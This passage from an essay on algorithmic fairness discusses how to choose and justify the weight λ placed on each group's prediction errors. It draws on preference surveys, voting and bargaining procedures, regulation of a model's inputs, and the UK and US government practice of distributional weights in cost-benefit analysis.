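These replies allow a moderate penalty on the gap where greater accuracy for the better-off group means less accuracy for the other. None of them supports minimising the gap regardless of how much accuracy is lost.

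### Is error the right thing to distribute?

Every rule so far relies on group risks, which don't show whether a model's errors help or hurt a group. The same two models illustrate this problem. The best coefficient for the blue group is 2. The minimax-regret model uses 1.67, so its predictions of how late blue borrowers will pay are about a sixth lower than the best predictions for them. The smallest-gap model uses 2.33, so its predictions are about a sixth higher. If the lender charges more when it expects later payment, it undercharges blue borrowers under the first model and overcharges them under the second, but the group's risk is 3.44 in both cases.

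Wilms and Heitz therefore assess fairness by how much each decision benefits or harms the person it concerns, which can depend on the outcome. For example, treatment helps a patient who has the disease and may harm one who doesn't. Their fairness scores can apply egalitarian, prioritarian, maximin or sufficientarian principles to these benefits and harms.

That change can reverse the verdict on a policy. In an example from Liang and Lu, a hospital knows only which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. Suppose 80% of the first group need treatment and 80% of the second don't. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is the right decision for 80% of each group. The risk gap is zero, and a social-welfare designer who values correct decisions would choose this policy however much they disliked inequality.

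But the policy fails equalised odds, a popular fairness criterion that requires equal treatment rates for people with the same need. To satisfy it here, the hospital must treat the same share of both groups, which makes only 50% of decisions right on average. For example, if it treats everyone, the decision is right for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Liang and Lu prove that for any designer who maximises accuracy subject to such a criterion, and any designer who maximises social welfare from behind the veil, there is a population on which the two disagree. They conclude that such criteria need a different justification, which may exist.

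*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on German credit data. It first found the lending policies with the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal approval rates for people who would repay. Measured by the lender's profit and the applicants' welfare, these policies covered only a small part of the range of possible outcomes, and often a poor part. How much utility the lender gave up for fairness also depended heavily on the theory of justice. With separate cut-offs for each group, the lender could serve the worse-off group well and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Removing all inequality in welfare between the groups left it with less than 75%.

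Even a measure of benefit may be too narrow. Liang and colleagues note that predicting crime perfectly for both groups would not address the historical injustices behind their different crime rates. They also cite Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe's point that a decision can be fair in a narrow context and still increase inequality elsewhere.

If these objections are right, the designer should measure loss by the harm or lost benefit of each decision. Varying λ then still traces a frontier, and the weight has to reflect only each group's size and priority. The method also works for an average over people with a given outcome, such as applicants who would repay. It does not work for an average over people who receive a given decision, such as accepted applicants, because a different model would accept different people.

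Even with the right loss, λ does not account for the lender's profit, which is one of the two things to be balanced in Gupta and colleagues' framework. The designer therefore needs another weight between the lender and the applicants.

λ is a weak remedy for past injustice, and at a credit score of 650, a higher weight could even mean fewer loans for Black borrowers. Changing the cut-off or the loan terms would help them more directly. The original λ makes most sense where a correct prediction is the benefit, as when a patient wants to know whether a lump is cancer.

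## Can people's preferred weights be measured and combined?

Theories of justice can lead to any λ from 0 to 1 for the same two groups, so some researchers ask people which trade-offs they would accept. Few people could name a λ, but most can say which of two models they prefer, and a few such choices narrow the range of possible weights. It is harder to know how far to trust the answers and how to combine many people's answers into one weight.

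### Halving the range

Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of red people and 20% of blue people. An alternative lowers the red group's error rate by a points and raises the blue group's by b points. Someone who judges models by λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b prefers the alternative if λa > (1 − λ)b, which means that λ is above b/(a + b). Each answer therefore rules out every λ on one side of that threshold. If the interviewer always puts the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves it:

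| Red group's error rate | Blue group's error rate | Threshold | Answer | Remaining range for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down 4 points | up 4 points | 0.5 | accept | 0.5 to 1 |
| down 2 points | up 6 points | 0.75 | refuse | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| down 3 points | up 5 points | 0.625 | accept | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| down 2.5 points | up 5.5 points | 0.6875 | refuse | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

Ten answers would narrow the respondent's preferred weight to a range less than 0.001 wide. The models don't have to exist, since the respondent compares only pairs of error rates.

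A mistake in an early answer can throw the estimate far off. If this person had refused the first offer by mistake, correct answers to the next three questions would still have led to the wrong range, 0.44 to 0.5. When the final range is right next to an earlier threshold, the interviewer should repeat the question that used that threshold.

The method also assumes that a single λ explains all the answers. Someone who wants the smallest sum of squared error rates would refuse the first offer in the table, because 16² + 24² is more than 20² + 20². The same person would accept it if the error rates started at 30% for red people and 10% for blue people. Asking the questions from several starting points would reveal that no single λ fits this person's answers.

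### Eliciting a whole measure of performance

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020), extend the method to people who care about several things at once. They assume that a person scores classifiers by

(1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × differences between groups.

This λ is a penalty on differences between groups, not a weight on one group's risk. The person may also mind some kinds of error, and some differences, more than others. Hiranandani and colleagues find all these weights in three steps:

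1. They ask about pairs of classifiers that have the same error rates in every group. The differences are then zero, so the answers depend only on the cost of each kind of error.
2. They give one group a classifier that predicts the same class for everybody. This fixes which group has the higher rate of each error, and the answers show how much each difference matters.
3. Only λ is now unknown. They work out the best classifier for each of two candidate values and ask which one the person prefers. The closer a candidate is to the true λ from either side, the better its classifier scores, so they can keep narrowing the range.

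The third step takes about 40 questions to find λ to within 0.001. By the paper's formula, finding all the weights takes several hundred questions with two classes and two groups, and tens of thousands with five of each. The main tests recovered the weights with small errors, but they used simulated respondents, who don't get tired.

They prove that the method tolerates some wrong answers, but only when the two classifiers' scores are nearly equal. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who misreads an easy question or one whose views don't fit the formula. They also suggest treating a whole population of users as the respondent, by releasing two classifiers and seeing which one people engage with more. Engagement seems a poor guide to what people think is fair, and a large group's habits would outweigh a small group's.

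### What people chose

In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) asked 136 Americans how to divide free rides to court, where missing a date can lead to jail. The imaginary district was half Black and half white. Black residents lived further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The vast majority of respondents were willing to let more people go to jail overall so that Black clients got more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but views varied widely within each party.

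*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a similar poll of 144 people, in which only 19% chose the policy that kept the most people out of jail. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 25%. Both polls were about who receives a benefit, so the answers can't be converted into a weight on prediction errors.

Fairness seemed to matter less in a study of job matching. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 US crowdworkers to pick the better of two invented models in each of twenty comparisons. Each comparison showed the models' predictions for ten job applicants, along with each applicant's race, expertise and actual hiring result. They used the choices to estimate how much each worker valued seven measures, including three of fairness, and sorted the workers into five clusters. The two largest clusters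 held 89% of the workers and showed no clear preference on the fairness measures. Workers in the three small clusters had stronger views but disagreed about which fairness measure to favour.

This is weak evidence that most people don't care about fairness. Twenty choices are very few for estimating the value of seven overlapping measures. The two models differed on only two applicants each time, and the workers had to spot any racial pattern themselves. They were also an unusual group, since about 95% had helped develop a machine-learning model.

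*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 people who had no expertise in AI. In individual sessions about credit ratings, the participants thought aloud while they chose which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each one, and how much unfairness to allow. They wanted to protect many characteristics that the law does not, chose different measures for different characteristics, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own measures. The sample is too small to show how common any of these views is. Still, a survey about λ for two fixed groups would settle in advance which groups to compare, and the participants' choices show that respondents may care about that decision.

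### Choosing equality at a cost

Some people will give up something for equality in ways that no λ can express. Liang and colleagues report that 31% of subjects chose more equal but wasteful divisions, a figure they take from *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007). *Pareto Damaging Behaviors* (2005), an earlier working paper by the same three researchers, suggests that a taste for making everyone worse off is rare, so the 31% probably does not reflect one.

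In that experiment, 58 subjects each made 50 choices about how to divide tokens worth real money between themselves and an anonymous partner. The options were arranged so that evening out the division usually meant throwing away one person's tokens without giving more to the other. Only 5% of the choices left both people with less than they could have had, and five subjects made 90% of those. Nearly 30% of the remaining choices cost one person tokens without helping the other. In almost three-quarters of these, the partner lost the tokens, and most of those choices made the division less equal.

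So much of the waste had nothing to do with equality. (The subjects were also dividing money between themselves and someone else, whereas a designer usually divides errors among other people.)

### Welfare weights from a large experiment

Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, measured the welfare weights of about 4,000 Americans with the halving method. Participants saw pairs of real people with different after-tax incomes, from $8,000 to $500,000. For each pair, they could move $500 from the richer person to the poorer one or choose another transfer, such as taking $1,200 from the richer person and giving $800 to the poorer. That alternative takes $700 more from the richer person and gives $300 more to the poorer, so anyone who prefers it must value a dollar to the richer person at less than 43 cents to the poorer one. Four choices placed each participant's weight in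 one of sixteen ranges.

About 65% of participants gave poorer people the higher weight. On average, the weights were proportional to income raised to the power −0.34, so a person with twice the income got about 0.79 times the weight. (Capozza and Srinivasan give 0.66, which doesn't match their formula.) The weights fell with income three to six times as steeply as those Hendren inferred from the US tax schedule.

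To see what this means for λ, suppose that the two groups are equally large, that blue people earn twice as much as red people, and that a unit of loss costs everyone the same amount of money. Then λ is 1/(1 + 0.79), or 0.56. Capozza and Srinivasan also varied the design of the experiment, which changed the answer:

| Version of the experiment | Weight on a person with twice the income | λ in this example |
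|---|---|---|
| Transfer described as a loss to the richer person | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Transfer described as a gain to both people | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Real money | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Hypothetical money | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Participant cannot receive any of the money | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Participant may receive some of the money | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The average weight favoured poorer people in every version, but its size varied a good deal. Showing participants exact incomes rather than income brackets may also change their answers. The real-money version showed exact incomes and gave an average weight of 0.69. The version in which participants could not receive any money also used real stakes, but it showed only brackets and gave 0.95.

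The answers were not arbitrary, since they predicted people's support for redistribution about as well as their party affiliation did. But the halving method can return a λ with three decimal places even when a change of wording would alter the first decimal place.

Surveys about prediction errors can frame the same trade-off in terms of error rates or numbers of mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are red and the rest are blue. Lowering the red group's error rate by one percentage point while raising the blue group's by one point sounds even-handed, but it means nine fewer mistakes about red people and one more about a blue person. Respondents might well accept the trade-off under one description and refuse it under the other, so a survey should show them both.

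### The median and the average

Suppose five people want λ to be 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. In a vote between 0.6 and any lower weight, the three people who want 0.6 or more will choose 0.6. In a vote between 0.6 and any higher weight, the three who want 0.6 or less will choose 0.6. The median, 0.6, therefore beats every alternative.

This result, the median voter theorem, requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person likes a weight less the further it moves from their favourite in either direction. People who judge models by their own weighted sum of the group risks have single-peaked preferences if the frontier is convex. As λ rises past a person's favourite, each further cut in the red group's risk raises the blue group's risk by more than that person thinks the cut is worth.

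The average of the five answers is 0.66. If the person who wants 0.3 claims to want 0, the average falls to 0.60, but the median doesn't change. Averaging therefore gives people a reason to exaggerate. The average also depends on the scale people use to state their answers. The average of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.7, but if the same two people give ratios of the weights instead, their answers are 1 and 9, and the average ratio of 5 corresponds to a λ of 0.83. The median of an odd number of answers gives the same λ on either scale.

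With three groups, two weights can be chosen freely, and majority voting can cycle. Suppose the groups are equally large and each wants as much weight as possible. Weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 lose to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, because the second and third groups both gain. The second set loses to 0.4, 0 and 0.6, which loses to the first set.

### When people vote for their own group

If 90% of voters are red and everyone votes for their own group, the median vote is λ = 1, as it would be with a red majority of 51%. In the one-coefficient example with equal noise, the red group's risk is then 1.00 and the blue group's is 5.00. At λ = 0.9, which counts every person equally, the risks are 1.09 and 2.92. Compared with that weight, majority voting raises each blue person's risk by about 2.08 to lower each red person's by about 0.09.

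Real voters are probably less selfish than this. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found similar patterns of answers across racial and ethnic groups, but Capozza and Srinivasan found that participants gave more weight to people with incomes like their own.

Averaging the selfish votes instead gives λ = 0.9, since 90% of voters choose 1 and the rest choose 0. Harsanyi's impartial observers, who don't know their own group, would all choose 0.9 too. More cautious observers would choose a lower weight, about 0.83 if they minimised the expected square of their risk. But nobody can forget which group they belong to. A survey can at best ask people to decide for others, as Capozza and Srinivasan did, or describe the groups without naming them.

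Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging, too, can marginalise people who care about fairness if most people don't. Such people made up 11% of the workers in their study, and a median might not reflect their preferences at all.

### Bargaining between representatives

Each group could instead send one representative to negotiate, which gives a small group as much say as a large one. The outcome then depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the fallback is a coin toss between the two groups' best models, the expected risks are 1.5 for the red group and 3 for the blue group. Han and colleagues' rule gives both groups the same share of their possible improvement over this baseline, which leads to λ = 0.8.

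If the fallback is a majority vote, the red representative would get the red group's best model without an agreement and has no reason to compromise, so λ stays at 1. Bargaining therefore protects a minority only if the majority would also be worse off without an agreement.

| Procedure, with 90% red voters | λ | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, everyone for their own group | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
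| Average of the same votes | 0.90 | 1.09 | 2.92 |
| Vote without knowing one's group | 0.90 | 1.09 | 2.92 |
| The same, with cautious voters | 0.83 | 1.20 | 2.21 |
| Bargaining, with a coin toss as the fallback | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Bargaining, with a majority vote as the fallback | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The representatives might instead agree on λ = 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1. The risks are then 1.64 and 1.16. The blue group gets 96% of what it could gain by moving from the red group's best model to its own, while the red group gets only 36% of what it could gain by the opposite move. Because the midpoint in λ does not divide the gains evenly, representatives should bargain over the risks rather than over λ.

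### Weighting groups when training language models

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Collecting these choices is expensive, so a developer may ask people about some pairs and use another model to predict their choices on the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) assign welfare weights to people to decide whose real choices to collect.

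The experiment used simulated people and a budget that covered 20% of the comparisons. Doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the people raised the quality of that group's data by 9 to 10 percentage points and used more than a third of the budget. Quality fell on average and for the tenth of people with the least accurate data. When the objective also gave strong priority to people with inaccurate data, the chosen group gained only about 4 points over equal weighting, but the others lost less.

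The weights hardly affected the trained model. Ding and colleagues compared four settings on two of their datasets and measured how well the model predicted the choices of people in the training data. The average score, the score for the chosen group and the score for the worst-served tenth each varied by at most 0.13 points. One likely reason is that the training objective weighted every comparison equally, so the group weights affected only which guesses the developer replaced with real choices.

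## Who should choose the weight?

Surveys, votes and bargaining can each produce a λ, but somebody has to decide whose answers count and whether to follow them. Engineers often set λ without noticing, by training a model in the ordinary way. Many engineers would say moral choices are not their job. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientists can avoid such choices, and much of that argument applies to engineers too.

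### Can engineers leave the choice to somebody else?

In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared checking a drug for a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Most people would demand stronger evidence about the drug. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

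Yes-or-no classifiers raise the same problem. If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, a lender should approve only applicants whose chance of repayment is above 80%. Koray Karaca argued in 2021 that people who build such classifiers have to judge how bad each kind of error is, and Justin Biddle has made a similar argument about tools that predict reoffending.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people act on them. One finding may have many uses, and an error may do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. An engineer who follows Jeffrey would report each applicant's chance of repayment and let the lender choose the cut-off.

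The choice of λ is harder to hand over in this way because λ changes the reported probabilities. At a credit score of 650, Jeffrey's reply works if the engineer can report separate delinquency rates for Black and White borrowers, 61% and 47%. If the engineer can report only one figure, the obvious candidate is the rate among all borrowers with that score. That is a true probability, but only for a borrower drawn at random from the whole population. It also weights each group by its size, so it is closer to the larger group's rate. And a simple model may be unable to match the true probabilities, so the engineer would have to decide which group's errors to reduce first.

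A better version of Jeffrey's reply is to train models at many weights, publish the whole curve and let somebody else pick a point on it. The engineer then no longer chooses λ, but has still chosen the groups, the loss and the data. In earlier examples, switching from squared to absolute loss reversed the choice of model, and counting rearrests instead of offences made the groups appear to conflict when they did not.

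Heather Douglas made the corresponding point about science in 2000. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classifying a borderline slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, and classifying it as healthy risks harm to the public. Even a scientist who reports only probabilities has already made many such judgements.

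If an engineer published a separate curve for each set of choices, the engineer would still decide which choices to include, and three ways of drawing the groups, two losses and two outcome measures already give twelve curves. Declining to weight the groups doesn't avoid the choice either, because ordinary training still implies a λ. Rosenfeld and Xu describe accuracy as a scarce resource, so that choosing a classifier means choosing who gets the correct predictions.

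Rudner's argument shows that somebody has to make a value judgement, but not that scientists or engineers are entitled to make it for everyone else. They can let others choose λ and challenge the choices that remain.

### Developers and the organisations that use their models

The developer knows most about the model and may be the only party that can draw the frontier, but it often knows much less about the people the model will score. Suppose a vendor sets λ = 0.5 in a diagnostic model and sells it to two hospitals. Everyone's errors count the same in the first hospital, where the groups are equally large, but in the second, where 90% of patients are red, an error about a blue patient counts nine times as much as one about a red patient. Neither hospital asked for this weighting, and the patients have no dealings with the vendor. The vendor also has a commercial reason to prefer the weight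 that gives the best overall accuracy, since buyers are likely to compare models on that figure. It can reasonably suggest a default, as long as the hospitals can change it.

The hospital or lender that uses the model knows the size of each group and can study how errors affect its members. It is usually accountable for its decisions, and it can offer remedies that changing λ cannot provide, such as better loan terms. But the weight that minimises its own costs may differ from the one that minimises harm to applicants. Liang and colleagues mention a bank whose blue customers are wealthier, so its loans to them are worth more. If the groups are equally large and a mistake about a blue applicant costs the bank twice as much, the most profitable weight is λ = 1/3, even if mistakes do more harm to red applicants.

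A company that recommends films can fairly defend its choice of weight by saying that businesses favour some customers over others all the time, and that unhappy customers can go elsewhere. That defence is weak if every lender buys the same credit score, and a defendant waiting for a bail decision cannot go elsewhere at all.

In 2021, Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe made the more general objection that most research on fairness takes the algorithm's objective as given. They ask who gets to choose it. One way to answer is to work out which welfare weights would make the algorithm optimal, and so whose interests it serves. On this view, persuading a lender to adopt a fairer λ doesn't solve the main problem, because the lender can change it back. This is a strong argument for having someone other than the lender choose λ, but they would still need a reason to prefer one value to another.

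### Legislatures and the people affected

Economists often leave the choice of weights to a "social planner", who may be fictitious, as Rosenfeld and Xu note. An elected legislature is probably the nearest real equivalent. Pak-Hang Wong argued in 2020 that reasonable people disagree about what fairness requires, so choosing a measure of fairness, or how much accuracy to give up for it, is a political decision. Legislatures exist to make such decisions, and they also represent people whom a lender has no commercial reason to consult, including the applicants it turned down.

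But a legislature cannot sensibly write a λ into a statute. The right number depends on group sizes and the loss, and lenders can retrain their models much faster than legislatures can amend laws. The legislature could instead set a principle, such as equal weight per person or a ceiling on any group's error rate, and have a regulator turn it into numbers. The regulator would depend on the companies for much of its information. A legislature can also neglect minorities, as in the earlier example where everyone voted for their own group and the red majority got λ = 1.

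The people affected know best what an error does to them. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders assign and negotiate weights on eight measures of fairness, partly to counter developers' bias. These weights multiply measures of fairness rather than group risks. Several of the measures compare similarly qualified people from different groups. In the experiments, the researchers chose the characteristic that defined "similarly qualified" for each dataset. Stakeholders who control only the weights would therefore have no say in that choice, which may matter as much as the weights.

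It is also unclear who should take part. A panel with one seat per group will tend to choose a different λ from a panel that gives each group a seat for every thousand applicants. Members need time, pay and technical help, and whoever provides these can influence the result.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish the interests of the decision-maker, the people it decides about, and a social planner who cares about how benefits are distributed. They propose showing everyone the available trade-offs before anyone commits to a rule, so that the parties can choose together. Seeing the trade-offs first should prevent some pointless arguments, for instance when the two groups' best models are almost the same. But it also lets a lender find the λ that suits its profits and think of a justification afterwards. To guard against this, each party could write down its reasons before seeing the curve and explain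 any later change of mind.

### Reasons and a division of labour

Reuben Binns has proposed a way to justify the choice, whoever makes it. He argues that organisations should defend their algorithms with public reasons, meaning reasons that all reasonable people could accept whatever their wider moral or religious views. "Errors hurt blue patients more because they have no other hospital" seems to pass this test, while "blue patients are more profitable" does not, at least for a public hospital. But a utilitarian and a prioritarian could both offer acceptable reasons for different weights, so the test narrows the range of λ without fixing a single value.

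Wong accepts that disagreement will remain and turns to a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care. The decision-maker must publish its decision and reasons, and the people affected must be able to recognise those reasons as relevant. People must be able to appeal, the decision must be open to revision, and somebody must enforce these requirements.

No single party has all the knowledge and authority needed to choose the weight, so it makes sense to split the decision. As shown earlier, λ/(1 − λ) is the product of three ratios between the groups: the number of people in each, the harm an error does to each member, and the priority given to that harm. The organisation using the model can count the people. The people affected and the researchers who study them can supply evidence about harm. Setting the priority is a moral judgement, and for courts,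 hospitals and major lenders it should be made by a body that the public can vote out. The developer then calculates λ and draws the curve. This process would be far too elaborate for a film-recommendation service, where the company can choose the weight itself.

### When the regulator controls only the inputs

A regulator that can inspect a model can prescribe a λ and check whether the group risks match it. Often, though, a regulator can only restrict the information a company uses. Liang and colleagues study a regulator that can remove inputs, merge categories or add noise before a company picks the model that minimises its own weighted sum of the group risks. They mention a 1997 case in which administrators at the University of California, Berkeley gave the law school only broad intervals for applicants' admission test scores, as part of an effort to influence whom it admitted.

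Suppose a lender sees three kinds of credit file. In each of two equally large groups, 40% of applicants have long files and all of them would repay, 40% have short files and none would, and 20% have mixed files. Of the applicants with mixed files, 80% of red and 30% of blue applicants would repay. The risk is the share of wrong decisions, so everything depends on the mixed files:

| Decision on mixed files | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk | Average risk | Risk gap |
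|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Refuse all | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Approve red, refuse blue | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the lender doesn't know applicants' groups and wants the lowest average risk, it will approve all the mixed files. A regulator with λ = 1/3 wants it to refuse them. The regulator can bring this about by relabelling short and mixed files as "not long". Only 18% of applicants in the merged category would repay, so the lender refuses them all.

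This fails if mixed files are too common. If 90% of files are mixed, 5% are long and 5% are short, 52% of the merged category would repay. The lender would then approve everybody, which is the opposite of what the regulator wanted.

Liang and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the regulator can bring about an achievable pair of risks exactly when the company likes it at least as much as deciding with no information. The regulator can reduce all the data to a recommendation to approve or refuse, and the company will follow it unless it would do better by treating everyone alike. With balanced inputs, the regulator can therefore reach the whole frontier if each group's best model passes this test. With red-skewed inputs, the red group's best model and the model with the smallest gap have to pass.

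Control of the inputs was enough to reach the whole frontier in one of their two hospital datasets but not in the other. The exception is almost certainly the care-management data. Equal error rates there would mean more mistakes in total than predicting that nobody is high-risk, since that prediction is seldom wrong for White patients, the large majority. A hospital that cared only about total error would ignore any data meant to produce equal error rates. (The rule also assumes that the regulator knows how the company weighs the two groups, which a company might prefer to keep to itself.)

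### When a ban makes every designer worse off

In the lending example, suppose the lender may use group membership. It approves the red applicants with mixed files and refuses the blue ones, which gives a risk of 0.04 for the red group and 0.06 for the blue group. A regulator that insists on equal risks can add noise to the red group's data to raise its risk to 0.06. If the lender can't use group membership, the lowest equal risk is 0.10, which it reaches by refusing a random half of the applicants with mixed files. Banning group membership therefore rules out a better outcome, whatever balance a designer wants between the two risks and the gap between them.

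Liang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever each group has a strictly lower risk than the other group under its own best model. If the inputs are skewed and each group's best model passes the company's test, at least some designers lose nothing from such a ban.

Banning other inputs can make sense mainly when group membership is unavailable. In another of their examples, half of each group is qualified, and a test identifies the qualified people perfectly in the red group but is right for only 60% of the blue group. If a company uses the test, its error rate is 0 for the red group and 0.4 for the blue group. A regulator that cares only about the gap between these rates would ban the test, leaving both groups with an error rate of 0.5. If the regulator can treat the groups differently, it can instead reverse a random 40% of the red group's results. The company still follows the results,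 because they are right 60% of the time, and both groups have an error rate of 0.4, which is better for both than the ban.

More generally, when group membership is available, every designer does worse by banning any other input that would change decisions in both groups than by letting the company see the best noisy version of it. This result depends on the noise, since the same regulator would rather ban the test than release it unaltered. Liang and colleagues suggest that, for similar reasons, forbidding universities to consider race may lead some to drop admission tests.

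If the regulator randomly reversed a red applicant's correct test result, the applicant would have an obvious complaint, because this is levelling down compared with ordinary use of the test. The finding is better read as a warning about bans than as a recommendation to corrupt people's data.

### How governments have set weights

Governments have chosen weights for groups when analyzing public spending and regulation. Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses in money, regardless of whose they are. Distributional weights are welfare weights that make gains and losses count more when they fall on poorer people.

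In the UK the Treasury sets the weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public projects, gives the formula

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3,

with incomes adjusted for the size and make-up of households. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. The exponent estimates how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, and the Treasury bases it on a review of international evidence. The Department for Transport's *DfT audit distributional weight analysis review DfT technical paper* traces the underlying formula for utility to a 2008 paper by Richard Layard and co-authors, who estimated the exponent from surveys of people's happiness.

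In 2023 the US adopted a very similar formula, with an exponent of 1.4, in Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to agencies on analysing regulations. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the Office published a draft in April, took public comments and issued the final version in November. To defend the exponent, the Office cited what it called the most comprehensive and up-to-date survey of the research. Agencies could choose whether to use weights, and could use a different exponent if they justified it, but they still had to report unweighted results.

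In the earlier example with two equally large groups, blue people earned twice as much as red people, and a unit of loss cost everyone the same amount of money. The official formulas give these weights there:

| Source of the weight | Weight on a person with twice the income | λ |
|---|---|---|
| No distributional weights | 1 | 0.50 |
| Survey by Capozza and Srinivasan | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| UK Green Book | 0.41 | 0.71 |
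| US Circular A-4 of 2023 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Switching from one government's exponent to the other's makes little difference to λ. Whether to use weights at all matters far more, and both official formulas favour the poorer group much more strongly than the Americans in the survey did.

Both governments derived their weights from estimates of how much good a dollar or a pound does. Of the three ratios, these estimates correspond to the ratio of harm, with everyone's priority set equal. Counting everyone's utility equally is a moral position, even though this method makes the weights look like a technical matter.

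Supporters and critics each accused the other side of bias. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights count everyone's welfare equally, because an unweighted dollar represents less welfare when it goes to a rich person. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against the US weights. In his peer review of the draft, *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, the economist Glenn Blomquist wanted the main estimates to use ordinary market values. He also wanted separate estimates of the effects on each group, so that decision-makers could weigh efficiency and distribution themselves.

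Critics also objected that regulation is a wasteful way to help the poor. With an exponent of 1.4, a dollar to a household on a third of the median income counts as $4.66. A rule could therefore pass the test even if it cost middle-income households $4 for every dollar it gave the poorer household. Both sides would be better off if the middle-income households handed over $2 instead. This is a good objection when the government could make that transfer. Similarly, before choosing a λ that greatly reduces accuracy for one group, a designer should ask whether better data or better loan terms would help the other group with a smaller loss.

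The US weights were in force only briefly. Agencies had to follow the 2023 Circular A-4 for proposed rules from March 2024. Soon after returning to office, President Trump ordered the Office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated purpose was to cut the cost of regulation, and it included no separate argument about the weights. In April 2025 the Office's new director, Russell Vought, also withdrew a companion circular on federal programmes that contained the same formula (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

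The British weights have stayed in place through a change of governing party, perhaps because analysts seldom use them outside policies that move income between rich and poor. Their use may be widening. Local Transport Today's *Appraisal changes to feature greater income equality* (2024) reported that Louise Haigh, then transport secretary, told a parliamentary committee that transport appraisals should recognise that £1 is worth more to people on lower incomes. Her former department later published *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (May 2026), a study it had commissioned on how to do this. One difficulty the study considers is that benefits can pass into other markets. For example, if a new railway line pushes up rents, some of the gain goes to landlords rather than the passengers whose incomes set the weight.

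Australia's approach is close to publishing the curve. In the country's transport planning guidance, ATAP's *Distributional and Equity Effects* describes a consensus against using weights. Analysts instead report how a project affects different groups, and can put a monetary value on the efficiency lost by choosing a fairer option. The decision-maker then judges whether the loss is worthwhile, and may judge differently from one project to the next without having to explain the differences.

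These precedents suggest that an official weight is easy to calculate but hard to make permanent. The next administration can withdraw a weight set in executive guidance. A statute would last longer but would be harder to correct if the evidence changed. The precedents also show the danger of applying one weight to a mixed group. If a third of a group earns half the national median income, a third earns the median and a third earns twice the median, the Green Book formula gives the group a weight of 1 because its median income matches the national one, even though its members' individual weights average 1.29.

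### What to record

HM Treasury requires analysts who use weights to show the unweighted results alongside. It also tells them to calculate switching values for the preferred option, meaning how far a key assumption would have to change before that option stopped being good value. Both habits would suit λ. A record for the regulator's choice in the lending example might contain this:

| Item | Entry |
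|---|---|
| Groups | Red and blue applicants, each half of the total |
| Loss | Share of wrong decisions, counting approvals and refusals equally |
| λ | 1/3 |
| Per-person weights | 0.67 for red applicants, 1.33 for blue applicants |
| Reasons | An error does blue applicants twice as much harm, because fewer of them have another lender; equal priority |
| Result | Risks of 0.16 for the red group and 0.06 for the blue group |
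| Result with equal per-person weights | Risks of 0.04 for the red group and 0.14 for the blue group |
| Switching value | λ = 0.4, reached if an error does blue applicants only 1.5 times as much harm |
| Decided by | The regulator, after hearing from the lender and both groups of applicants |
| Review | In one year, or earlier if the blue share of applicants falls below 43% |

The switching value shows how much the decision depends on the claim about harm. If a survey found that errors hurt blue applicants only 1.4 times as much, the regulator should let the lender approve the mixed files after all.

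The review date matters because the right λ changes with the groups' shares of applicants. If the blue share fell from 50% to 30%, the regulator would have to raise λ to 0.54 to keep the same ratio of per-person weights. That is above the switching value, so the old model would no longer be right. The switch happens when the blue share falls below about 43%.

A lender may be reluctant to keep such a record, because a signed statement that it deliberately weighted two racial groups differently could become evidence against it in court.

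## Does the law allow a designer to weight groups differently?

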